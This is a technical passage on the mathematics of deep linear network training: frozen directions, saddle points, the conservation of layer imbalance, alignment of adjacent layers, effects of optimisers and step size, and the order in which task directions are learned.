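Frozen directions can also limit the rank that training can reach. In the 7-8-9 network of zeros and ones, the outputs of W_1 span the first three hidden units, and W_2 has nonzero weights only on the first and fourth. Gradient descent can extend the outputs of W_1 to the fourth unit and give W_2 nonzero weights on the second and third, but the last four units are frozen. The end-to-end map therefore can't exceed rank 4, although the widths would allow rank 7. The network with three copies of diag(1, 0) is stuck at rank 1 for the same reason.

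An idle direction in the barcode is not always frozen. Suppose W_1 sends x to (x, 0) and W_2 sends (h_1, h_2) to h_1 − h_2. The idle direction (1, 1) is not orthogonal to (1, 0), which W_1 produces. If the target is 2, the error is 1, and a step with η = 0.1 changes W_1 to (1.1, −0.1) and W_2 to (1.1, −1). The barcode still has one idle direction, but it is now a multiple of (1, 1.1). Counting the frozen directions requires the dimension of the combined span of col W_l and row W_(l+1), which the ranks of the products do not determine.

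In deeper networks this argument often rules out no directions. With widths 3, 8, 8 and 3, a random W_2 has rank 8, so it maps no direction in the first hidden layer to zero, and its outputs span the second. Each update to W_2 still has rank at most 3, but its directions can change from step to step. For orthogonal starting weights, however, a theorem shows that training stays within a low-dimensional space throughout.

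### Input directions that the data lack

For the first layer, P is the identity and the update is Q^T E Σ_xx, whose rows lie in the span of the training inputs. If v is orthogonal to every training input, then Σ_xx v = 0 and, without weight decay, W_1 v never changes. As Wendin and Altafini show, weight decay adds −γW_l to each layer's training equation, where γ sets the strength of the decay, so W_1 v shrinks in proportion to e^(−γt).

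Gradient descent can change the weights for an input direction that is irrelevant to the task, but not for one that is absent from the data. In the running task, the target output does not depend on x_3, but x_3 varies in the data, so any response to it raises the loss and gradient descent reduces that response. If x_3 were zero in every training example, the loss would not depend on the third column of W_1, and that column would keep its starting values throughout training.

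The network's predictions can still change in the absent direction because the later layers change. Suppose x_3 is always zero in training, and let both matrices start as diag(0.1, 0.1, 0), except that the first hidden unit also receives 0.1 times x_3. The first output's initial response to x_3 is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Training raises the first diagonal entry of each matrix to √3, so that the product of the two entries is 3. The 0.1 in the third column of W_1 does not change, but W_2 now multiplies it by √3, so the response grows to about 0.17. A new input with x_3 = 1 moves the first output by that amount, although nothing in the training data supports it. A single matrix that started from the same end-to-end map would have kept its response at 0.01.

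In *Deep Linear Networks can Benignly Overfit when Shallow Ones Do*, Chatterji and Long (2023) worked out how much this matters when there are more input dimensions than examples, which makes absent directions unavoidable. They study benign overfitting, in which a model fits noisy training data exactly and still predicts new data well. All linear maps that fit the training data exactly agree on the span of the training inputs. One of these maps is the minimum-norm solution, which has the smallest sum of squared entries and no response to absent directions. A trained deep network that fits the data exactly therefore equals the minimum-norm solution plus its leftover response to absent directions.

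Fitting noise does the same harm at any depth, because the noise affects only the shared part. The leftover response adds a term to Chatterji and Long's bound on the prediction error. This term is proportional to the squared size of the response times the total variance of the weaker input directions, divided by the number of examples. Chatterji and Long then consider networks that start with random first and last layers and identity matrices in between. If the network is wide enough and the last layer starts large enough, their bound on the extra term goes to zero as the first layer's starting weights do. In simulations with three weight matrices and 100 examples, shrinking the last layer's starting weights also worked, but they could not prove this in general.

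Neither the bounds nor the simulations showed a benefit from depth. A random leftover response is usually a poor estimate of the true one, so it tends to add error. In ReLU networks, the error also grew with the starting scale of the first layer. Frozen input directions cannot explain this, because those networks had 500 random examples with only ten inputs each, so no direction was absent from the data.

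### When the gradient vanishes but the error does not

For the running task, let W_1 and W_2 both be diag(√3, 0, 0). The end-to-end map is diag(3, 0, 0), so the error E is diag(0, 1, 0) and the loss is ½. Yet W_2^T E and E W_1^T are both zero, so the gradient is zero. W_1 does not respond to x_2 and W_2 cannot produce the second output, so changing either matrix alone cannot reduce the error. The error would fall only if both changed, but a gradient measures the effect of one small change at a time.

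Such weights form a critical point, where all the updates are zero. With white inputs, a network of any depth at a critical point has learned some task directions at full strength and the others not at all. This follows from the updates for the first and last layers. The update for W_1 is zero, so (W_L ... W_2)^T E = 0, and multiplying on the left by W_1^T gives W^T E = 0. The update for W_L is also zero, so E (W_(L-1) ... W_1)^T = 0, and multiplying on the right by W_L^T gives E W^T = 0. The column spaces of W and E are therefore orthogonal, and so are their row spaces. Since W + E is the target map, the singular value decompositions of W and E together make up that of the target.

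In 1989, Baldi and Hornik described the critical points of networks with one hidden layer in this way. In their version, the end-to-end map at a critical point is the least-squares solution followed by a projection onto the span of some of the task's output directions. The running task has four such maps.

| Strengths learned | End-to-end map | Loss | Two or more hidden units | One hidden unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
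| none | 0 | 5 | saddle | saddle |
| 1 | diag(0, 1, 0) | 4.5 | saddle | saddle |
| 3 | diag(3, 0, 0) | 0.5 | saddle | global minimum |
| 3 and 1 | diag(3, 1, 0) | 0 | global minimum | out of reach |

Wendin and Altafini count 2^m loss values for a task with m outputs when the input and hidden layers are at least as wide as the output. They assume that all strengths are nonzero and distinct. The running task has three outputs, but its count is not eight because the third strength is zero, and the map is the same whether or not the network learns it.

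### Why the other critical points are saddles

Kawaguchi's theorem rules out bad local minima for the squared loss, and the running task shows how the network can escape the other critical points. If both weight matrices again start at diag(√3, 0, 0), changing the second diagonal entry of W_2 from 0 to 0.01 leaves the end-to-end map the same, because W_1 sends nothing to the second hidden unit. But the update for W_1 is now diag(0, 0.01, 0) instead of zero, so the loss can fall. Trager and colleagues prove that such a change is possible at any critical point where the end-to-end map has less than the maximum rank r and the gradient of the loss with respect to that map is not zero. Other weights arbitrarily close to the point compute the same map but are not critical, so the point is a saddle.

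With one hidden unit, the map diag(0, 1, 0) already has the maximum rank, and every set of weights that computes it is critical. Escape is still possible by turning the map towards the stronger task direction. Let the hidden unit respond to the input direction u = (sin θ, cos θ, 0) and write to the output along the same direction. The best strength for that direction is 1 + 2 sin² θ, which leaves a loss of

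5 − ½ (1 + 2 sin² θ)².

The loss falls steadily from 4.5 at θ = 0° to 3 at 45° and 0.5 at 90°, where the network computes diag(3, 0, 0). In general, a network that has learned a weaker task direction instead of a stronger one can lower its loss by rotating the weaker direction into the stronger one.

Escape from a saddle can be slow because some saddles in deeper networks have no downward curvature, such as the one at the origin of a network with three scalar weights. Wendin and Altafini find that if the network has learned a weaker direction but skipped a stronger one, the loss always curves downwards along some direction out of the saddle. They also find that there is no downward curvature if the network has learned exactly the r strongest directions, every weight matrix has rank at least r, and at least three have rank exactly r.

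Some weights that compute diag(3, 0, 0) are not critical at all. If W_1 = diag(3, 0, 0) and W_2 is the identity, the update for W_1 is the error itself. A rank condition from Trager and colleagues distinguishes the two cases. They count the independent directions in which small changes to the weights can move the end-to-end map. With two weight matrices, three inputs and three outputs, that number is

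3 rank(W_1) + 3 rank(W_2) − rank(W_1) rank(W_2).

When both weight matrices are diag(√3, 0, 0), a gradient step can change the product in 3 + 3 − 1 = 5 independent directions. The space of 3-by-3 matrices has nine dimensions, so four are blocked, including the entry where the error lies. With the identity as W_2, the number is 3 + 9 − 3 = 9 and nothing is blocked.

For a filling network of any depth, no direction is blocked exactly when every hidden layer meets at least one of two requirements. Either the product of the matrices after the layer has rank d_L, so the layer can affect every output direction, or the product of the matrices before it has rank d_0, so every input direction reaches the layer. A critical point that satisfies this condition cannot be spurious, and for a convex loss it is a global minimum. If a bottleneck restricts the rank, the condition is that the end-to-end map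 has the maximum rank r. Critical points that satisfy it are pure but can still be saddles, such as diag(0, 1, 0) with one hidden unit. Random starting weights satisfy the condition with probability one, but training can still pass near critical points that do not, and slow down there.

Yun and colleagues turned the landscape results into a test for global minima. In a filling network, a critical point is a global minimum if the end-to-end map has full rank, and a saddle otherwise. With a bottleneck, a global minimum also requires the product of the matrices after the narrowest layer to have the strongest output directions as its column space. These conditions are much easier to check than global optimality in most nonconvex problems, which have no efficient test in general. But the test assumes a full-rank target, so in the running task it would misclassify the solution diag(3, 1, 0), which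 has rank 2, as a saddle. Based on the algebra above, a possible fix for white inputs is to compare the rank of the end-to-end map with the rank of the target.

The guarantee for bottlenecks still holds when inputs are correlated, because the correlation amounts to multiplying W on the right by an invertible matrix, which preserves rank. It can fail for other quadratic losses. For 3-by-3 matrices of rank 1, the ordinary squared loss almost always has three critical points, one of which is a minimum. Trager and colleagues report that after almost any linear change of coordinates on the nine entries, the equations for a critical point have 39 complex solutions, and the number of real local minima varies with the target.

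### What the first step does to the features

Containment limits where an update can go, and in one setting we can calculate what the first update does to every hidden layer. *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks* (Bhandarkar and Hanin, 2026) considers a network with a single output and random Gaussian starting weights, in the limit of infinitely wide hidden layers. Bhandarkar and Hanin scale the output so that it starts near zero and the hidden layers still change noticeably in that limit, then take one full-batch gradient step.

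To measure the change, they use each layer's feature kernel. This is a table with one entry for each pair of the n training inputs, namely the dot product of their hidden vectors divided by the layer's width. Before training, it equals the kernel K of the raw inputs, whose entries are dot products of inputs divided by d_0, because wide random layers preserve these products. After one step, the kernel of hidden layer l is

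K + (η² / n²) × l(l + 1)(2l + 1)/6 × K y y^T K,

where y is the list of target outputs. The added term has rank one and points along Ky, which adds up the targets of all the examples with weights that reflect how similar their inputs are. Two inputs become more alike if this crude estimate gives them outputs of the same sign, and less alike if the signs differ.

The depth factor for layer l is the sum of squares 1² + 2² + ... + l². It is 1, 5, 14 and 30 for layers 1 to 4, so for the same step size the fourth layer changes 30 times as much as the first by this measure. The largest square arises because the updates to the l matrices below layer l all shift its features along the same direction, so the shifts add up before the dot product squares them. The smaller squares come from shifts in earlier layers, which the random matrices partly scatter into other directions. Bhandarkar and Hanin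 simulated networks with ten hidden layers and up to 5,000 units per layer, and the measured factors approached the predicted ones as the width grew.

Bhandarkar and Hanin test whether the new features help using kernel ridge regression, which fits the targets using only the kernel and a penalty, the ridge, that shrinks the predictions. Switching from the old kernel to the new one multiplies every prediction by the same constant, which is at least 1. Without a ridge, the constant is 1, so the gradient step doesn't affect the predictions. With a ridge, the larger predictions undo some of the shrinkage, which reduces the systematic error but amplifies the noise. This is a modest kind of feature learning because it doesn't change the ranking of the predictions.

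The trade can help if the inputs vary more in one direction than in the others and the target depends on that direction. In their model, the strong direction has variance 1 + γ and all others have variance 1. The signal-to-noise ratio is the squared alignment of the target with the strong direction, divided by the noise variance. With five times as many inputs as examples and γ = 10, their formula guarantees a gain over the best ordinary ridge regression if this ratio is between about 0.13 and 0.48. Gains outside that range are possible but not guaranteed. If all directions have equal variance, or the target does not depend on the strong direction, no choice of step size, layer and ridge penalty beats well-tuned ridge regression on the original inputs.

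The step size η must also be large, because the effect disappears in large problems unless η² times the depth factor is comparable to the number of inputs. With 1,000 inputs, the two are equal at η ≈ 32 for the first layer and η ≈ 6 for the fourth. The calculation covers only one step, so it does not show whether the early advantage lasts.

### Optimisers that break containment

The results on frozen directions depend on the form of the update, so they hold only for some training methods. Stochastic gradient descent preserves them because each batch gives an update of the same form, with inputs from the same span. Momentum also preserves them, because it adds up past gradients, all of which are zero along a frozen direction. However, a momentum step can fall outside the current row and column spaces, since the older gradients were computed at earlier weights. Clipping the gradient's overall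 norm preserves the results too, because it only rescales the gradient.

Adam divides the step for each weight by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradient. This changes the ratios between entries, so the step generally leaves the subspace that contains the gradient. Suppose all the training inputs are multiples of (2, 1). Every row of the gradient for W_1 is then also a multiple of (2, 1), which is orthogonal to (1, −2). Adam's first step moves each weight by roughly the same amount, whatever the size of its gradient, so the rows of the update become multiples of (1, 1). The dot product of (1, 1) and (1, −2) is −1, so the step changes how W_1 responds to (1, −2), a direction that never occurs in the data. RMSProp and other methods that rescale the step for each weight separately have the same effect.

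The exception is a frozen direction that coincides with a single unit. If x_3 is zero in every example, the gradients for the third column of W_1 are exactly zero, and Adam leaves them at zero. Adam's effect on frozen directions therefore depends on the choice of coordinates, whereas rotating the coordinates makes no difference to plain gradient descent. Methods that rescale a whole matrix can avoid this problem. Muon, for example, makes the nonzero singular values of the momentum matrix roughly equal but keeps its singular directions, so frozen directions stay frozen. Under Adam, the network with eight hidden units still has at least two unused hidden directions at every step, but these generally change from step to step.

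## Predicting when adjacent layers line up

Each layer's update depends on the layers around it. Under gradient flow, this dependence fixes a relation between the two weight matrices on either side of a hidden layer. From this relation and the starting weights, we can predict how closely the output directions of one layer will match the input directions of the next.

### The conservation law

Let G be the negative gradient of the loss with respect to the end-to-end map, which for the squared loss is E Σ_xx. With P as the upstream product of W_l and Q as its downstream product, gradient flow follows

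dW_l/dt = Q^T G P^T.

The next layer, W_(l+1), has the upstream product W_l P. Its downstream product, Q', satisfies Q' W_(l+1) = Q. Multiplying its equation on the left by W_(l+1)^T therefore gives

W_(l+1)^T dW_(l+1)/dt = Q^T G P^T W_l^T = (dW_l/dt) W_l^T.

Now add each side to its own transpose. The left side becomes the rate of change of W_(l+1)^T W_(l+1), and the right side becomes the rate of change of W_l W_l^T. The two rates are equal, so the matrix

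C_l = W_(l+1)^T W_(l+1) − W_l W_l^T

stays constant throughout training. This matrix is the imbalance between the two layers.

The derivation uses no property of G, so the law holds for any data and any smooth loss that depends on the weights only through the end-to-end map. Since C_l is symmetric, it contains d_l(d_l + 1)/2 separate constants, or six for a hidden layer of three units. Taking its trace shows that the difference between the sums of squared weights in two adjacent layers stays constant during training. In the network with two scalar weights and target 1, this difference is w_2² − w_1², so training from (2, 0.005) ends near (2.06, 0.49) rather than at (1, 1).

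Conservation laws are common in mechanics, but gradient flow decreases the loss, and Lindsey and Menon (2025), in *Regularization Implies balancedness in the deep linear network*, call it surprising that gradient flow has so many. They trace the laws to the network's symmetries. For a symmetric matrix S and a tiny number ε, replacing W_l with (I + εS) W_l and W_(l+1) with W_(l+1) (I − εS) leaves the end-to-end map unchanged to first order. The loss is therefore also unchanged to first order, so its gradient must be perpendicular to this change in the weights. Applying this condition to every S gives the conservation law again.

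### What balance implies

Two adjacent layers are balanced if their imbalance is zero, meaning W_l W_l^T = W_(l+1)^T W_(l+1). The eigenvectors of W_l W_l^T are the output singular directions of W_l, and those of W_(l+1)^T W_(l+1) are the input singular directions of W_(l+1). The eigenvalues of each matrix are the squared strengths of the corresponding layer. Balanced layers therefore have the same nonzero strengths, and the output directions of W_l can serve as the input directions of W_(l+1). It follows that the row space of W_(l+1) equals the column space of W_l.

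If every adjacent pair is balanced, the hidden directions cancel in the product, and each end-to-end strength is the L-th power of the corresponding strength in each layer. In a balanced solution of the running task, both layers have strengths √3 and 1 if L = 2, and all three layers have strengths of about 1.44 and 1 if L = 3. The barcode of a balanced network contains only single points and bars that run from input to output, because no layer discards what the previous one produces.

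Under gradient flow, a balanced network stays balanced, so its layers stay aligned. But any hidden direction it does not use at the start stays unused. For example, if both layers in the running task start at diag(0.1, 0, 0), they are balanced, and training ends at diag(3, 0, 0) with a loss of ½. Menon and Yu (2025), in *An Entropy Formula for the Deep Linear Network*, cite a theorem of Bah, Rauhut, Terstiege and Westdickenberg that the end-to-end map of a balanced network keeps its starting rank throughout gradient flow.

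Alignment is weaker than balance. For example, the layers diag(2, 1) and diag(3, 1) are aligned but not balanced. Wendin and Altafini prove that gradient flow preserves balance but not, in general, alignment alone. This is because, under the conservation law, W_1 W_1^T and W_2^T W_2 change by the same symmetric matrix over a short time. Suppose that matrix has off-diagonal entries k and zeros on the diagonal. The eigenvectors of diag(4, 1) then turn by about k/3 radians, while those of diag(9, 1) turn by only about k/8 because the gap between the eigenvalues is larger, so the layers drift out of alignment. When the layers are balanced, the two matrices have the same eigenvalue gaps, so their eigenvectors turn by the same angle.

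### An exact fit with misaligned layers

Consider a network with one input of variance 1, two hidden units, one output and a target of 3. W_1 is a column w and W_2 is a row v, so the network multiplies its input by the dot product v · w. Under gradient flow,

dw/dt = (3 − v · w) v, dv/dt = (3 − v · w) w.

Start from w = (2, 0) and v = (0, 2), so that the input goes to one hidden unit and the output reads from the other. Adding and subtracting the two equations shows that w + v grows by a factor e^s while w − v shrinks by the same factor, where s increases during training. This gives

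w = (2 cosh s, 2 sinh s), v = (2 sinh s, 2 cosh s), v · w = 4 sinh 2s.

The product reaches 3 when e^(2s) = 2, so training ends at w = (2.12, 0.71) and v = (0.71, 2.12). The loss is zero there, but the cosine between w and v is only 3/5 = 0.6, an angle of 53 degrees. The imbalance is still diag(−4, 4), its initial value. The loss depends only on v · w, so nothing pushes the layers into closer alignment.

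With starting values of 0.2 instead of 2, the same calculation ends with both vectors close to (1.2, 1.2) and a cosine of about 0.9999. For a general starting value a, the final cosine is

3 / √(9 + a⁴).

Both networks start with perpendicular directions and both fit the target exactly. Only the size of the starting weights separates them.

### Bounding the angle from the starting weights

The same reasoning applies to larger layers. Since W_(l+1)^T W_(l+1) and W_l W_l^T differ by the fixed matrix C_l, the Davis–Kahan theorem, a standard result on how eigenvectors respond to a perturbation, limits the angle between their eigenvectors. Take the r strongest output directions of W_l and the r strongest input directions of W_(l+1). The sine of the largest angle between the two subspaces is at most

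‖C_l‖ / (σ_r(W_l)² − σ_(r+1)(W_(l+1))²),

where ‖C_l‖ is here the largest singular value of C_l, σ_r is the r-th largest strength, and the denominator must be positive. In the example with two hidden units the bound is 4/5 = 0.8, which is exactly the sine of the final angle.

For the running task with L = 2, the squared strengths of the trained layers are close to 3, 1 and 0. With an imbalance of 0.04, the strongest direction can differ between the layers by up to about 1 degree, and the plane of both task directions by up to about 2 degrees. Adding layers loosens the bound because it brings the strengths closer together. With ten layers, the squared strengths are about 1.25 and 1, and the same imbalance allows the strongest direction to differ by up to about 9 degrees.

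The imbalance is quadratic in the weights, so making the starting weights ten times smaller makes the imbalance a hundred times smaller. Square layers of width d are often initialized with random entries of variance 1/d. The squared strengths then range from 0 to about 4, the imbalance is of order 1, and the bound gives no guarantee for the running task. Smaller starting weights improve alignment but slow early learning.

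### Classification, where the weights keep growing

With the squared loss, the weights stop growing once the network fits the target. Ji and Telgarsky (2018), in *Gradient descent aligns the layers of deep linear networks*, study a setting in which they never stop. The network has one output, whose sign classifies each input as +1 or −1. Ji and Telgarsky make three assumptions:

- The data are linearly separable, meaning that some linear map gives every example the correct sign.
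- The loss falls towards zero, without reaching it, as the output grows in the correct direction, and rises without limit in the wrong direction. The logistic loss is an example.
- The starting weights are not a critical point, and their loss is no higher than that of a network that always outputs zero.

They prove that under gradient flow, the loss tends to zero and the weights of every layer grow without limit. Each layer's weight matrix, divided by its Frobenius norm, tends to a rank-one matrix. The output direction of each of these rank-one matrices lines up with the input direction of the next.

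The last layer is a single row, so it has rank one from the start. The imbalances are fixed, which means the other layers can differ from rank one only by a fixed amount. More precisely, the squared strengths of a layer, leaving out the strongest, never add up to more than a constant D that depends only on the starting weights. The strongest one grows forever, so the rest become negligible. For the cosine between the strongest directions of adjacent layers, Ji and Telgarsky show that

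1 − cos² ≤ (D + σ_1(W_l(0))² + σ_1(W_(l+1)(0))²) / σ_1(W_(l+1))²,

where (0) marks the starting weights.

The layers may approach their limiting alignment only after the loss is already very small. Suppose the network with two hidden units is trained on a single example, x = 1 with label +1, using the exponential loss e^(−p), where p is its output v · w. From w = (2, 0) and v = (0, 2), the weights follow the same path as before but no longer stop at p = 3. The cosine between v and w is p/√(p² + 16). It reaches 0.9 at p ≈ 8.3, where the loss is about 0.00025. At p = 30 it is 0.991, but the loss is then about 10^(−13), far below the level at which people normally stop training.

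The assumption about the starting loss is also necessary. In Ji and Telgarsky's example, two weights start with w_1 = −w_2 and are trained with the exponential loss. The weights are balanced, but they only shrink towards zero, and the output never becomes positive.

For the exponential and logistic losses, Ji and Telgarsky also show that the end-to-end map converges in direction to the maximum-margin classifier, the unit vector that keeps the closest examples as far as possible from the decision boundary. This holds for almost all data sets in which those closest examples span the input space. A single linear layer converges to the same direction, so depth does not change the final classifier here. The results also hold for gradient descent if the steps shrink as the weights grow, but Ji and Telgarsky do not prove them for a constant step size.

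### Exact alignment with several outputs

With several outputs, the last layer no longer forces the others towards rank one, and several directions have to line up at once. In *On Alignment in Deep Linear Neural Networks*, Radhakrishnan, Nichani and colleagues (2020) characterised the data for which exact alignment can last throughout training with the squared loss. Their strict definition requires a starting point from which gradient descent reaches zero training error, keeps the layers aligned after every step and never turns the hidden layers' singular directions.

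For networks with at least three square layers, they prove that this is possible exactly when there are orthogonal matrices U and V that make both

U^T Σ_yx V and V^T Σ_xx V

diagonal. In other words, the inputs must have a set of perpendicular, uncorrelated directions that Σ_yx maps to perpendicular outputs. White inputs always meet this condition, because U and V can come from the singular value decomposition of the target map. Autoencoders, which learn to reproduce their inputs, also meet it.

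Even a small correlation between inputs can break the condition. Suppose x_1 and x_2 in the running task have correlation ρ, with 0 < ρ < 1, while the desired output is still (3x_1, x_2, 0). The uncorrelated directions in the plane of x_1 and x_2 are now (1, 1, 0) and (1, −1, 0). Σ_yx maps them to multiples of (3, 1, 0) and (3, −1, 0). The dot product of these two vectors is 9 − 1 = 8, so the outputs are not perpendicular.

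Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained networks with three weight matrices on data that violate the condition. On random data with nine inputs and nine outputs, the layers started aligned but did not stay aligned. The layers also lost alignment on 256 MNIST digits, both with the squared loss and with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification.

Convolutional layers face a further obstacle to alignment because they apply the same small filter at every position of an image and so have few free weights. For images of size m by m, with m at least 4, a linear convolutional autoencoder with 3-by-3 filters cannot both be aligned and reproduce a generic set of at least m² images, unless every layer only rescales the image.

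For networks with one output, by contrast, Radhakrishnan and colleagues show that there is a starting point from which the layers stay aligned for any data set that gradient descent can fit exactly. Every layer starts with rank one and aligned with its neighbors, and training turns only the first layer's input direction.

These results may seem to conflict, but they concern different claims.

| Result | Starting weights | Data and loss | What follows |
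|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced start | zero imbalance | any data, any smooth loss | exact alignment throughout gradient flow; directions may turn |
| Angle bound | imbalance small relative to the gap in squared strengths | any data, any smooth loss | approximate alignment |
| Ji and Telgarsky | loss no higher than for zero output, not a critical point | separable data, one output | the strongest directions align in the limit |
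| Radhakrishnan and colleagues | specially chosen | squared loss, special data if there are several outputs | exact alignment after every finite step, with fixed hidden directions |

For example, a balanced network with three weight matrices stays aligned under gradient flow on the correlated version of the running task. Its hidden directions turn together, although under the strict definition they would have to stay fixed. The fit with cosine 0.6 is also consistent with all four results, since its starting weights are neither balanced nor small and its final weights are finite.

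### Measuring alignment in trained weights

To measure how well two adjacent layers line up:

1. Compute the singular value decomposition of both layers and choose a number of directions r at a clear gap in their strengths.
2. Put the r strongest output directions of W_l into the columns of a matrix U, and the r strongest input directions of W_(l+1) into the columns of V. The singular values of U^T V are the cosines of the principal angles between the two subspaces. If all of them are 1, the subspaces are the same.
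3. Compute the imbalance C_l before and after training. Dividing the root of its sum of squared entries by the sum of the same quantity for W_(l+1)^T W_(l+1) and for W_l W_l^T gives a relative imbalance between 0 and 1.
4. Repeat step 2 with random subspaces of the same dimensions.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues instead average the dot products of matching singular vectors. That measure can mislead when singular values are nearly equal, because the individual vectors are then almost arbitrary. For example, two layers can use the same plane, so that the principal angles are zero, and still have singular vectors 45 degrees apart, with a dot product of 0.71.

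The random baseline matters because chance alone can produce large cosines. For two random r-dimensional subspaces of a d-dimensional layer, the average squared cosine is r/d, but the largest cosine is much higher than this suggests. With r = 10 and d = 100, the average squared cosine is 0.1 and the largest cosine is about 0.6. If 2r exceeds d, at least 2r − d of the cosines equal 1 whatever the weights are. In a layer of two units, random directions have an average absolute cosine of 0.64, so a cosine of 0.6 in such a layer is no better than chance.

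Ji and Telgarsky measure how close a layer is to rank one by dividing its largest singular value by the square root of the sum of its squared weights. They also apply this ratio to the dense layers of AlexNet, a nonlinear image classifier. The ratio is 1 for a rank-one matrix and at least 1/√d for any d-by-d matrix. A random d-by-d matrix has a ratio of about 2/√d, so a ratio above the minimum is not by itself evidence that training had an effect.

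The imbalance helps explain a measured angle. If the imbalance has kept its starting value, the conservation law applies and the angle bound should hold. If it has shrunk, something other than gradient flow has changed the weights, such as large gradient steps or weight decay, which removes imbalance exponentially.

### How finite steps break the law

Each step of gradient descent changes the imbalance by η² times a difference between squared gradients, because the terms proportional to η cancel, as they do in gradient flow. The number of steps in a fixed stretch of training is proportional to 1/η, so the total drift is roughly proportional to η. The terms still cancel with minibatches, which use only some of the examples in each step, but not with Adam, which rescales each weight's update separately.

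In the network with two hidden units the effect has a simple form. If g = 3 − v · w is the current error, one step multiplies the whole imbalance by

1 − η²g².

The imbalance therefore shrinks until the network fits the target, provided the steps are not too large. Starting from w = (2, 0) and v = (0, 2), training with η = 0.01 removes less than 1% of the imbalance, and training with η = 0.1 removes about 9%. With η = 0.25, the first step overshoots the target, moving the output from 0 to 6, and the second returns it to 0. These large errors remove most of the imbalance, and training ends with a cosine of 0.996 instead of 0.6.

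A step size of 0.25 could not have led to the original, misaligned solution, because that solution is too sharp. The sharpness of a minimum is the largest second derivative of the loss in any direction, and gradient descent with step size η can settle only where the sharpness is below 2/η. In this network, the sharpness equals the sum of the squared weights, which is 10 at the misaligned solution, where the cosine is 0.6, and 6 at a balanced one. The misaligned solution is therefore stable only for η below 0.2, and the balanced solutions only for η below 1/3.

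Ghosh, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Linear Networks Beyond the Edge of Stability*, extend this picture to any depth. At the edge of stability, where the sharpness hovers around 2/η, the loss goes up and down from step to step but falls over longer periods. Ghosh and colleagues prove that the balanced solutions are the flattest, with a sharpness of

L s^(2 − 2/L),

where s is the strongest task strength. If η is small enough for the network to settle, the gap between the layers' squared strengths shrinks while the loss oscillates and then stalls. If η is so large that even the balanced solutions are unstable, the oscillations continue and the gap decays to zero. Their proof covers step sizes up to √2 times this threshold and sufficiently small starting weights. In a test with three 50-by-50 layers and task strengths of 10, 9.5 and 9, the gap decayed to zero once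 the step size was large enough for all three strengths to oscillate.

Ghosh and colleagues assume that the singular directions are already aligned and no longer moving, so their result explains how the strengths become equal but not how the directions line up. Large steps do both in the example with two hidden units, but that example does not show that they would do so in wide layers with several outputs.

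### The geometry of balanced weights

Each fixed value of the imbalances defines a surface in weight space, and gradient flow stays on the surface where it starts. With two scalar weights, these surfaces are the hyperbolas w_2² − w_1² = constant. The weights that compute a given map x form another hyperbola, w_2 w_1 = x, which crosses the first family at right angles. Training moves the weights along one hyperbola of the first family, crossing those of the second as x changes. *The geometry of the deep linear network* (2024) uses conic sections like these to illustrate the general case, in which the balanced weights form several strata, one for each rank.

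On the hyperbola w_2 w_1 = x, the points closest to the origin are the balanced ones. Lindsey and Menon generalize this to square layers, proving that among all weights that compute a given full-rank map, the balanced ones have the smallest sum of squares. For two layers, Radhakrishnan and colleagues show that this minimum is twice the sum of the end-to-end strengths. In the example with two hidden units, the minimum is 6, while the misaligned solution's sum of squares is 10. Lindsey and Menon also study a flow that reduces the sum of squares while holding the end-to-end map fixed, and find that every entry of the imbalance decays in proportion to e^(−2t). Their proof uses methods from algebraic geometry and control theory, where engineers had already used balancing to choose among equivalent descriptions of a system.

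Menon and Yu count the freedom that balance leaves. With L square layers of width d, the balanced weights of full rank form a surface of dimension

d² + (L − 1) d(d − 1)/2.

In the set of balanced weights, d² dimensions determine the end-to-end map, and the rest correspond to rotations of the hidden layers. For two 3-by-3 layers, which have 18 weights, the set has 12 dimensions, 9 for the map and 3 for rotations. The balanced weights for a given map therefore form a set of finite volume, which Menon and Yu calculate for maps with distinct strengths. They treat the logarithm of this volume as an entropy, by analogy with counting the microscopic states of a gas. For L = 2, the volume is proportional to the product of √(σ_i + σ_j) over all pairs of end-to-end strengths, so maps with larger strengths have a larger volume of balanced weights.

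Balance also lets us follow the end-to-end map during training without tracking the separate layers, because the map's rate of change then depends only on the map itself and the loss. This is not possible in general, because weights with the same product can learn at different speeds, as in the earlier example with two scalar weights.

In *The Continuum Limit of the Deep Linear Network*, Pfaff and Uhlenbeck (2026) study this geometry as the number of layers, L, goes to infinity. They take each layer to be the identity plus a correction of size 1/L, so that the layers approach a continuous path of matrices. The imbalance between neighbouring layers then shrinks like 1/L², and after rescaling it has a finite limit. The resulting equations match a reduced form of Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe fundamental forces. Pfaff and Uhlenbeck present the limit as plausible but do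 not prove it rigorously.

In very deep networks, minimising either the sum of squared weights or the squared size of the rescaled imbalance favours balanced weights, but the calculation suggests a practical difference between them. The first quantity grows without bound as layers are added, because each layer's matrix is close to the identity. The second remains finite, so Pfaff and Uhlenbeck consider it the better one to minimise.

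## Calculating the order in which directions are learned

When the layers are balanced and aligned with the task, each task direction has the same strength b in all L layers and strength a = b^L in the end-to-end map. With whitened inputs the directions stay fixed, so we only need to find how each a grows.

### One equation for each direction

Let s be the target strength of a direction. The gradient for one layer is the error, s − a, times the strengths of the other L − 1 layers:

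db/dt = b^(L−1) (s − a).

Since a = b^L, its rate of change is L b^(L−1) times that of b. This gives the equation that Saxe and colleagues derived:

da/dt = L a^(2 − 2/L) (s − a).

Time t is the number of gradient steps multiplied by the step size. A single layer obeys da/dt = s − a, so the rate of learning depends only on the error, s − a. With more layers, the error is multiplied by L a^(2 − 2/L), which is close to zero when a is. A direction that the network has barely begun to learn therefore grows slowly, even if its error is large.

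With two layers the equation becomes da/dt = 2a(s − a), the logistic equation that biologists use for population growth. Integrating it gives the time to grow from a_0 to a,

t = (1/2s) ln [a(s − a_0) / (a_0(s − a))],

and solving for a gives an S-shaped curve:

a(t) = s e^(2st) / (e^(2st) − 1 + s/a_0).

A direction's end-to-end strength reaches half its target s at t = ln(s/a_0 − 1)/(2s), where a_0 is its initial strength, so directions with larger targets are learned first. The table shows these times for the running task when every direction starts with a_0 = 0.001.

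| Layers | Strength 3 reaches half | Strength 1 reaches half | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 3.45 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 3.14 | 9.14 | 6.0 |
| 4 | 5.22 | 15.53 | 10.3 |

In a single layer, both directions start to grow immediately and reach any given fraction of their targets at the same time. Each added layer delays both directions and increases the time between when one is learned and when the other is.

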